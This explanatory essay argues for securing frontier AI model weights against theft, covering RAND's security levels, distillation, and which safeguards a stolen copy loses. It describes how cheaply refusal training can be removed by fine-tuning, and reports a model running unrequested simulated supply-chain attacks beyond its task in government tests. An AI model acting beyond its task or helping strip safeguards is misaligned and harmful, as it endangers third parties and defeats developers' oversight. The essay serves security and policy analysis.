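# Preventing the theft of AI model weights as a safeguard against careless deployment

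## Model weights, safeguards and what counts as theft

Weight security means preventing people from obtaining a trained AI model without its developer's authorisation. Companies first cared about it because a trained model is expensive property, but it is now also a question of AI safety. Developers of the most capable models train them to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them, and a thief who runs a stolen copy can drop both precautions. Later writing on the subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the American research institute RAND.

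### The file and its price

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and software agents, consists of a fairly compact program and a very large set of numbers. The program, or architecture, sets which calculations the computer performs and in what order, while the numbers, called weights, determine the results. When a user types a question, the computer breaks it into tokens (word fragments, roughly four for every three words) and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It picks one and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

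A model's weights are numbers that start at arbitrary values. During training, the developer's computers adjust them in tiny steps, first over an enormous body of text and then over exercises and graded answers, until the output is useful. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, and they exist only as a pattern across the weights. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) already took up terabytes of storage in 2024.

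Producing that file costs far more than using it. RAND reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These prices are out of date, but the gap between them matters more, and headline figures for training tend to understate it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 study, points out that this sum left out all the earlier research and trial runs, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who copies the finished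 weights avoids paying for the final run and the research behind it.

Someone who steals the weights still needs engineering skill, enough specialised hardware to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from their structure. The thief's cost per token would probably be higher than that of a large company with its machines running near capacity. Nevo called all of this "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability".

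A copy is also permanent. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the loss. The copy runs on the holder's own machines, where the developer cannot shut it off, and the holder can duplicate it at will. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes, but it has no equivalent step for stolen weights, because their value is in the file itself rather than in access to something else.

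### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Safeguards are anything that limits harmful use or harmful behaviour of a model. Some are built into the weights, and the best known of these are refusals. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as one for help with a weapon, until it does so routinely. Because this training changes the weights, a stolen copy will at first refuse the same requests as the original. The new holder can remove the refusals with further training, as Nevo noted in the same interview.

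The rest of the protection runs on the developer's own computers, around the model. Before a commercial AI service accepts a request, the company has checked the customer's account to some degree, and it may refuse customers from certain countries altogether. A filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous topics, examines the request before the main model processes it, and another can examine the answer before the customer sees it. If the model can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, the developer decides which ones and limits what it can do with them. Staff can also monitor logs of the traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal, and close the accounts behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several of these measures in use at one company, including classifiers that look for suspicious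 patterns in traffic, stricter verification for some types of account, and a ban on commercial access from China.

Someone who steals the weights does not have to defeat the developer's filters or deceive its monitoring staff, because neither is part of the file.

The safety of the most capable models can depend heavily on this outer layer of safeguards, though the degree varies from model to model. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. In those cases, the developer judged that the model and its safeguards together were acceptable to release. A thief would run the model without those safeguards, or with only the ones he chose to rebuild.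 Anyone who runs a model with fewer precautions than its developer took is, for the purposes of this argument, a careless deployer, whether the reason is malice, haste or indifference.

### Theft and what people confuse with it

Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. An outsider may break into the company's systems, an employee may carry the file out, or someone with legitimate access may leak it. In each case, the actor ends up with the model and all of its abilities on machines they control. News coverage often uses "theft" more loosely, for events in which nobody obtains the weights.

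Distillation is the most common source of confusion. It means training one model on another's answers, usually a weaker model on a stronger one's. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to train their own. That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a wider accusation against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as common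 industry practice.

Even if the accusations are right in every detail, the companies would not have Claude itself. They would have a large collection of Claude's answers and, after paying for training, a different model with different weights that can do some of what Claude does. They would also have depended on continued access to Claude. Anthropic says that it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that held the weights would not have needed to return to the service, though it would have had to steal again to get the newer model. The developer has some control over distillation, but new accounts replace banned ones, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes buyers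 who acquire logs of other people's legitimate conversations, which no account check by the developer would stop.

Distillation and theft can both produce a model without the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to retain them. That seems plausible for filters and monitoring, which the original model's answers don't include, while the new developer decides which refusals to train in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and offers no tests of the distilled models to support its claim.

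Misuse through the developer's own service is even further from theft. A customer gets a model to help with something harmful while it runs on the developer's computers. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist in cyber operations. Hackers who do this through a company's service have only their accounts and the answers they have received. They may do serious damage with these, but the developer can find them in its logs, close their accounts and tighten the filters for all users. The hackers would then have to start again under the new rules.

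In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek did so with R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and Tom's Hardware notes that many of the flagship Chinese models are also open. People who download an open-weight model, like a thief, have a complete file that they can run and retrain as they like, without monitoring by the developer. But open release is the developer's choice, and the developer can first test the model with release in mind and decide against publishing. If it does publish, defenders get the model on the same day as attackers, whereas a thief may be the only outsider who has it, possibly without anyone knowing. Weight security concerns only closed models because, as RAND concludes, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

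Stealing know-how is also distinct from stealing weights. The techniques for making a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that these techniques can be worth more than any single model, since a rival can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. But the rival still needs its own computing power and staff to build those models. A group that could never train a frontier model therefore gains much more from stolen weights than from stolen techniques, which are of little use to it unless it sells them.

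### RAND's five security levels

Saying that a company protects its weights "well" means little without saying against whom. RAND therefore created a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the most capable attacker that a developer at that level can expect to stop. Nevo and his colleagues built the scale with help from about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND describes the attackers by type and rough size.

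| Level | Attacker to stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
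| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The gap between the third and fourth levels is larger than the difference in attackers' budgets suggests. From SL4 upwards, the attacker also has the resources of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top countries can each mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but only a handful at SL5. Insiders share a level with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though an insider may have no budget.

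The definitions also become weaker at higher levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of the attacker's attempts, while at SL5 one could only plausibly claim that the system would thwart most attempts. The experts agreed closely about what the two lowest levels require and much less about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, hopes to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's draft.

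RAND also counted 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. The count includes distillation because RAND's study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it, so it covers somewhat more than theft in the sense used here. The scale does not indicate which level a given model needs, which depends on what the model can do and what would happen if someone else had it.

### An open question

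A capability can reach careless deployers without any theft. If the American agencies are right, R1, which is free to download, gained abilities from closed American models without a break-in. Independent development is also getting cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that took $78 million of computing would take about $10 million two years later.

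In Rodriguez and Harris' interview, Luisa Rodriguez raised a related doubt with Nevo, asking whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation surpasses it. Nevo partly agreed where countries compete for the best models, though he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Where the fear is that someone will use a model to do something terrible, he did not care that the company would have a better one a few months later, since the stolen one would still work for that purpose. His answer addresses the stolen model becoming outdated, but not the case in which many other people soon have one just as good and the thief only had it first. It therefore leaves open how much theft adds to the danger, given that capabilities spread anyway.

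## The argument that careful developers must prevent theft

One doubt about AI safety work is that it goes into the wrong models. Companies that train their products to refuse dangerous requests already take some care, and they are improving systems that exist now. Any disaster may come from a more capable system that a less careful group builds later, and the safeguards on older products will not limit that system.

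Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, take a version of this worry seriously. They wrote for governments and foundations that fund work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. They warn that techniques that work on current models may fail on more capable ones, and that success with current models could then mislead people into thinking the danger will stay low. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which Microsoft could apparently have made less blatantly misaligned with existing training methods. They suspect it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode alerted many people to the danger and did little harm.

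A related concern is that safety tests and standards might "slow down the cautious actors while the incautious ones race forward". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this answer when Rob Wiblin asked him for the best objection to them in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He still thought them worth having on balance.

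The central reply in the case for weight security is that an incautious group could steal a dangerous system instead of building one. It could then run the careful company's model without the safeguards.

This answers only part of the worry, because it covers groups that could run a frontier model but could not train one as good. It does not address a careless company with its own researchers and data centres. Guest and colleagues thought access to other people's models was the more important problem. When they wrote, few actors could produce the most powerful systems, which took rare expertise and tens of millions of dollars, but anyone who obtained the weights could cheaply adapt the model for their own purposes.

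The complaint about distraction also applies less to security than to refusal training. A company that learns to control access to its servers and vet its staff can keep using those practices when it trains the next model.

### From hacked laboratories to stolen weights

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, made an early version of the argument in 2022. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim worked on AI governance. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They illustrated the security problem with GPT-3, which could write passable prose and little more, so nearly everything they feared lay in the future.

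Ladish and Heim argued that AGI could cause human extinction if its developers make mistakes, so whoever builds it should be extremely cautious. But AGI would also be valuable, so states and companies that fall behind will be tempted to hack the leaders, and some of these hackers will care about the risk less than the developers they steal from do. They concluded that protecting the leading developers lowers the chance that dangerous systems end up with "incautious actors hacking other groups". They also expected it to reduce competitive pressure on those developers. They don't explain why, but presumably a company that expects rivals to copy its work within weeks gains little by taking its time.

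Ladish and Heim doubted that anyone could easily prevent theft. A modern AI system relies on an enormous amount of other people's software, any piece of which an attacker might exploit. The Linux kernel alone has over 20 million lines of code. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets, despite the very high stakes. Ladish and Heim wanted companies to start working on security at once because it is hard to add to an organisation later.

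Ladish and Heim were concerned with theft of all kinds, including code, chip designs and strategic plans, while Karnofsky concentrated on the weights. In the 2023 interview he named security as one of four things humanity needs to get right, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and a successful AI company that is also careful. He thought a thief's freedom to run and retrain the model mattered whatever one fears about AI, since people who worry about weapons and people who worry about models with goals of their own both have reason to want few people to have the weights. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, which he and the programme both disclosed, because he is married to the president of Anthropic, a company that presents itself as a careful developer.

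Wiblin objected that even if very strong security made a theft cost a billion dollars, a large state would pay it, so the only safe course might be not to train such models at all. Karnofsky answered that abstaining helps only if everyone in the world agrees to it forever. He also disputed that a billion-dollar operation would be routine for anyone. Difficult operations go wrong, and a thief who fails several times may lose enough months for the theft to matter much less. Wiblin then suggested that partial security might create false comfort, the same danger that Guest and colleagues see in alignment work. Karnofsky thought the opposite more likely, because a company whose many security experts all warn that its model is exposed will feel less safe than one that has never checked.

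His answer is persuasive about the company's own staff. It is less clear that customers and governments would hear the same warnings.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues added an explanation of why a thief might deploy a dangerous model without wishing to do harm. A developer considering a release weighs its own gains against its own losses, but in a catastrophe most of the losses fall on other people. The developer will withhold a very unsafe model out of self-interest and release a very safe one, which benefits society. Between these is a range they call the dangerous valley, where the expected gains from release outweigh the expected losses for the developer but not for everyone else.

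The range can be wide, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing a model gains the developer 10 and the rest of society another 10, while in a catastrophe the developer would lose 100 and society as a whole, including the developer, would lose 1,000. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 2%. The developer would therefore not release a model with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If safety work lowers the chance to 5%, the developer releases the model and expects to gain 5, while society as a whole expects to lose 30, so partial safety work has made the expected outcome worse for society. Further work that lowers the chance to 1% makes the release good for both.

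Guest and colleagues recommend strong security around the weights of the riskiest models because it reduces the number of actors who can make this choice. A further reason, going by the numbers above, is that ordinary self-interest could lead a thief to deploy a less safe version of the same model. Suppose someone steals the model whose developer has reduced the risk to 1%, partly with filters and monitoring that run outside the weights. The thief runs it without them, and the risk goes back up to, say, 5%. If he weighs his own gains and losses exactly as the developer would, he still deploys it. A thief who expects to escape the consequences will accept a higher risk, and one who wants a catastrophe will accept any risk.

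Some of the other remedies Guest and colleagues propose for the valley do little about theft. For example, governments could require a licence to release a high-risk model, but a thief would ignore the requirement. Restricting access to large computing clusters helps somewhat more, since a thief needs hardware, though running a model takes far less of it than training one.

Careful training can even make a stolen model more valuable to the thief. Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem", in which an AI system that reliably does what its master wants is more useful to a master with bad intentions and less likely to backfire on him. In their account the master is usually the developer. A thief who retrains a stolen model to serve him is in the same position, except that someone else has paid to make it reliable. Guest and colleagues still expected alignment work to be highly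 beneficial once funders dealt with such problems. But a developer who spends heavily on making a model dependable and little on guarding it may be doing some of the work a thief would otherwise have to do.

### Whom the locks should keep out

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the argument in terms of national security. They propose that states treat advanced AI somewhat as they treat nuclear material. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the only option is to keep the capability away from them, a goal that even hostile governments share. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because loose material threatened everyone. The paper argues that Washington and Beijing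 have a comparable interest in keeping the weights of the most capable models out of terrorist hands.

That makes weight security a possible subject for agreement between rivals. Ladish and Heim, who saw states mainly as attackers, had not suggested this. It also reduces the level of security companies need. Hendrycks and colleagues call security that could stop a superpower "implausible" and advise companies to defend against well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that expelling them and moving everyone else to an isolated site would drive away talent without stopping the spies. These measures could also increase the danger of escalation between states that rely on watching each other. They add that publicly releasing weights capable of helping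 with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, since a superpower is much less likely than a terrorist group to make a bioweapon.

Ladish and Heim, by contrast, wanted defences against state hackers because states are the likeliest thieves. The disagreement is about how careless a state would be. If a rival government would guard and use a stolen model about as responsibly as the company that trained it, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the extra cost is hard to justify on safety grounds. But that is not safe to assume of any government that believes it is in a race, and a copy held elsewhere also gives terrorists another chance to steal the model.

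Whether current security is adequate depends on which attackers developers are expected to stop. Protothema, a Greek news site, relays a *Financial Times* report of December 2026 in which two people familiar with security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify this. The third level covers crime syndicates and insiders, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues ask for. The two companies would therefore nearly meet that standard but fall far short of Ladish and Heim's. They may be further from meeting even the lower standard than the report suggests. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic conceded in its August risk report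 that its measures were insufficient against both sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers.

### Five premises

Each of these writers stresses a different part of the case. Put together, it needs five premises.

1. The model is dangerous without its safeguards. If it is harmless in anyone's hands, theft is a commercial loss for the developer and nobody else needs to care.
2. Theft removes the safeguards. If the refusals inside the weights were sufficient by themselves and a thief had no way to strip them out, a stolen copy would be little more dangerous than a paid account.
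3. Someone is able and willing to steal the model. Where nobody can, existing security is already good enough, and where nobody wants to, it doesn't matter how good it is.
4. The thief would be less careful than the developer. A thief who rebuilt every safeguard would add one more deployer, but not a worse one. The comparison depends on the developer too, because locks on the doors of a reckless company protect only the company.
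5. The thief could not soon get the same capability another way. If an equally good model will be free to download next month, preventing the theft gains one month.

All five premises must hold for the same model, the same thief and the same period, which is harder than it looks. A terrorist group fits the premise about carelessness, but it may lack both the hackers to take the weights and the hardware to run them. A major state has both, but it also has its own reasons for caution. It may also be able to train a comparable model within a year or so, which weakens the last premise. The argument is strongest for actors in between, such as a government with good spies and no frontier AI industry, or for cases where a capable thief takes the weights and then sells, leaks or loses them to someone less capable and less careful.

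Each premise is also a matter of degree. A model can be slightly or extremely dangerous without its safeguards, and "soon" can mean three weeks or three years. Weak support for one premise makes security less valuable, but not worthless.

The five premises leave out a drawback of weight security. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that measures to limit who can build and deploy advanced AI may concentrate power, and weight security has the same effect when it works. The fewer people who hold the most capable models, the more depends on those people's restraint. Someone who trusts the leading companies less than Karnofsky does could accept all five premises and still be uneasy about the result.

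### Why the number of deployers matters

A single reckless deployment may cause a disaster, so the risk depends on how many actors could deploy a dangerous model as well as on how careful they are on average. Suppose each actor who holds such a model has a 10% chance of deploying it recklessly, independently of the others. The chance that all n actors refrain is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This rises from 10% with one actor to 19% with two, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though each actor's chance of recklessness stays the same.

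The actors' decisions are probably not independent. They read the same research and follow the same news, so they will tend to be cautious or bold together. If all five always decided alike, the chance of at least one reckless deployment would stay at 10%, the same as for a single actor. A weaker correlation is probably more realistic. Suppose all five see the same safety test and then decide independently. Half the time the result is reassuring and each has an 18% chance of deploying recklessly, and half the time it is alarming and the chance is 2%. Each actor's average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one reckless deployment falls from 41% to 36%.

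Dependence can also raise the figure. If no two actors would ever both deploy recklessly, perhaps because the first to deploy takes the whole prize and the rest give up, the chance that one of the five does so rises to 50%, the highest it can go while each actor's probability stays at 0.1. Those individual probabilities may also rise, because competitors hurry each other. Ladish and Heim hoped security would relieve this pressure. If having four rivals raises each actor's probability to 0.15, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of the five deploys recklessly is 56%.

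The assumption that everyone is equally careful matters more for the question of theft. Suppose four careful developers each have a 2% chance of deploying recklessly. If these chances are independent, the risk that at least one of them does so is about 8%. Adding a fifth developer like them raises the risk to just under 10%, while adding a thief with a 30% chance instead raises it to 35%. Nearly all of the thief's contribution comes from his carelessness rather than from the addition of a fifth actor. The premise that thieves are less careful than developers therefore matters more to the argument than a simple count of actors suggests, even when there are few actors.

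### Are current models dangerous without their safeguards?

When Ladish and Heim wrote, the danger was a prediction. By the end of 2026 there was direct evidence on the first of the five premises. Most of it came from the companies that make the models, and most of it was about computer security.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. It still released the model in September, but in a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI was grading its own product, and an AI company has some interest in making its products seem powerful. But it also has an interest in selling them, and OpenAI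 withheld capabilities that most of its customers would have paid for. That is hard to explain unless the company believes the public version is acceptable only because of its safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a case closer to theft. It examined Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking, switched off. The training inside the weights was left in place, so the test resembles a stolen model that the thief has not yet modified. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack compromises software that other organisations rely on in order to reach them. The attacks were simulated, so the figures don't show how Astra would fare against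 a company with active defenders. More disturbingly, nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. A thief who wanted a stolen model for some ordinary purpose might therefore cause damage he never intended.

The most dramatic case involved encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agency told operators of national security systems to move to newer encryption methods and to isolate and monitor any equipment they could not fix at once. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses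 in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The two companies say they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and that they have tightened security around their most capable models. Those safeguards would not stop a thief who had removed them from his copy, so protection against him depends on the tightened security.

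The significance of the findings is unclear, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that appears in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic say the newer encryption standards don't share the flaws, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The companies have withheld their methods, for good reason, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did and how much the companies' researchers did. A thief without such researchers might get much less out of the same weights. He might also steal the findings instead, since they would be a smaller file and easier to carry. The danger from these particular flaws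 will shrink as organisations replace the old encryption methods, though a model that found one set of weaknesses may well find others.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that, in biology, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is therefore claiming that the unprotected model gives capable people real help, but not at the most dangerous level the company tests for.

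Hong and colleagues found no such help in a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory with or without AI assistance. Of those with assistance, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. This result counts against the claim that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a virologist. It is better evidence than a developer's opinion in one respect, because it measures what people did in the laboratory rather than what a model can write about the work.

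However, the trial is weak evidence that models give no help at all. The percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 succeeding in one group and five out of 76 in the other, so the groups may differ by only one person. With numbers that small, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI assistance runs from cutting the success rate by about four fifths to nearly tripling it. The models also dated from mid-2025, about a year before Mythos 5 and more than a year before Astra, and no comparable trial has yet used 2026 models.

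The two findings also concern different people: Hong and colleagues studied novices, while Anthropic was writing about well-resourced groups. Anthropic's finding is more relevant to theft, because an organisation that can break into a frontier AI company and assemble the hardware to run the stolen model is well resourced, and it can probably hire people with laboratory experience. The trial would be more relevant if the thief published the weights and amateurs could download them.

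## Which safeguards a stolen model loses

Theft removes only some of a model's safeguards, because others are in the stolen file. Much of the evidence that frontier models are dangerous comes from tests in which the developer had switched some safeguards off, so a stolen model is only partly comparable to the models tested.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it sits | What the thief has |
|---|---|---|---|
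| Account checks and bans | Limit who can use the model | The developer's service | Nothing |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Separate models on the developer's computers | Nothing, unless he steals those models too |
| Monitoring | Reveals misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model | The developer's logs, software and staff | Nothing |
| Tool limits and standing instructions | Restrict what the model can reach and how it behaves | Software around the model | Nothing, though he can write his own |
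| Later fixes | Correct faults that come to light after release | New versions of the model and its filters | Nothing made after the theft |
| Refusals | Turn down dangerous requests | The weights | A copy of them, which he can remove |
| Missing knowledge | Leaves the model unable to help with some subjects | The weights | The same gap, until he fills it |

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) count updates among the controls that a developer loses once others have downloaded its model. When someone discovers a jailbreak, a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals, a company that hosts the model can correct the fault for all its customers at once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people running the copies choose to install it. The developer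 doesn't send a thief the fix at all, so the stolen copy keeps every fault it had when it was taken, including those that the developer has since described in public.

In principle, some safeguards could be built into the chips instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes hardware that would log training runs and cap the computing power available to anyone who cannot show that the work is authorised. Thieves need chips, so these controls would restrict them too. But this is still a proposal, and chips without the controls would stay in use for years after chips with them first went on sale.

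### The price of removing refusals

A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but very little further training can undo them. Toh and Jain report that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes.

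Protection against retraining had not improved much by the end of 2026. Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, write that a few steps of retraining can often undo current refusal methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) states that no known method definitively prevents someone with the weights from retraining them for harm.

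This is likely because refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its abilities intact. A model that declines to explain something usually still has the explanation in its weights. Researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself after training, a technique called unlearning, but the results so far have been poor. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods.

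Today's frontier models are probably much larger than Llama 2-Chat, and retraining them costs more. But the computing needed grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same job on a model twenty times as large would cost about $4,000 at 2023 prices. That is within the budget of the single professional hacker at the second of RAND's five levels. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, which stops most amateurs. But a thief needs that hardware to use the model at all, so retraining adds little difficulty. The thief also has to retrain the model only once, and can then pass the modified copy to people who could not have made it.

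Removing the safeguards from a larger model costs more, but it may also increase the model's dangerous capabilities by more. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow.

Gomes objects that this proves less about weights than it seems to, because customers can sometimes remove a model's refusals without having its weights. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model on their own examples. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues, who used such a service to compromise the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting who gets the weights addresses the wrong problem.

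Refusals were never a strong barrier by themselves. But a customer who retrains a hosted model does it on the developer's computers, where, as Toh and Jain say, the developer can detect the change and revoke it. The developer can't do this when a thief modifies a stolen copy.

### Versions that never had refusals

A thief may not need to remove a model's refusal training. Developers keep versions with little or no such training, often called helpful-only models, because refusals would interfere with tests of what the model can do. Every model also goes through a stage after it has learned from a large body of text and before the developer trains it to refuse. If the developer saves the weights at that stage, they contain most of the model's knowledge without the trained refusals.

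OpenAI said in an August 2026 technical report that its research work, including training and testing, often goes without the safeguards used in its commercial products. The company counts both classifiers and safety training among those safeguards. For hacking tests, it switches off the classifiers to measure a model's full ability. This is a sensible way to find out which safeguards a product needs, but it means that the least restricted version of a model exists before the public version.

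Being able to choose which copy to steal helps the thief more than the money he saves, since stripping the refusals was cheap anyway. A company might guard the weights of its finished product closely while researchers pass experimental versions around on less protected machines. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI moved the saved copies of one family of research models into restricted storage and removed those it could find from their original locations. By 23 July staff had reported all work with the family shut down, but six days later they found another copy still running.

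Few people used that last copy, and nothing suggests that anyone stole it. Still, OpenAI took days to account for every running version of a model it was trying to contain. Weight security that covers only released models would leave unprotected some of the files a malicious thief would most want.

### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can avoid part of the problem by never training the model on the dangerous material. A thief who removes the model's refusals then gains little, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

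*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help with weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small model to review the flagged documents in the last phase, so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

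O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the public questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they built harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. Their other abilities showed no decline.

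The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much retraining, and several hundred steps are usually enough to undo such safeguards.

The attack was still cheap, at around $100 for about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips if each rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can manage a hundred steps of retraining can probably manage thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The harmless biology texts in their experiment came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection on actual weapons would be harder to put together. That scarcity would stop many people who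 download a model for free, but it would do less to stop a government, which can hire biologists.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could use a passage containing the answer nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped against this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. They argue that this weakness is less serious because a person who can find the right passage can also read it himself. That seems fair for a single fact, but less so for information spread across many papers that only an expert could piece together.

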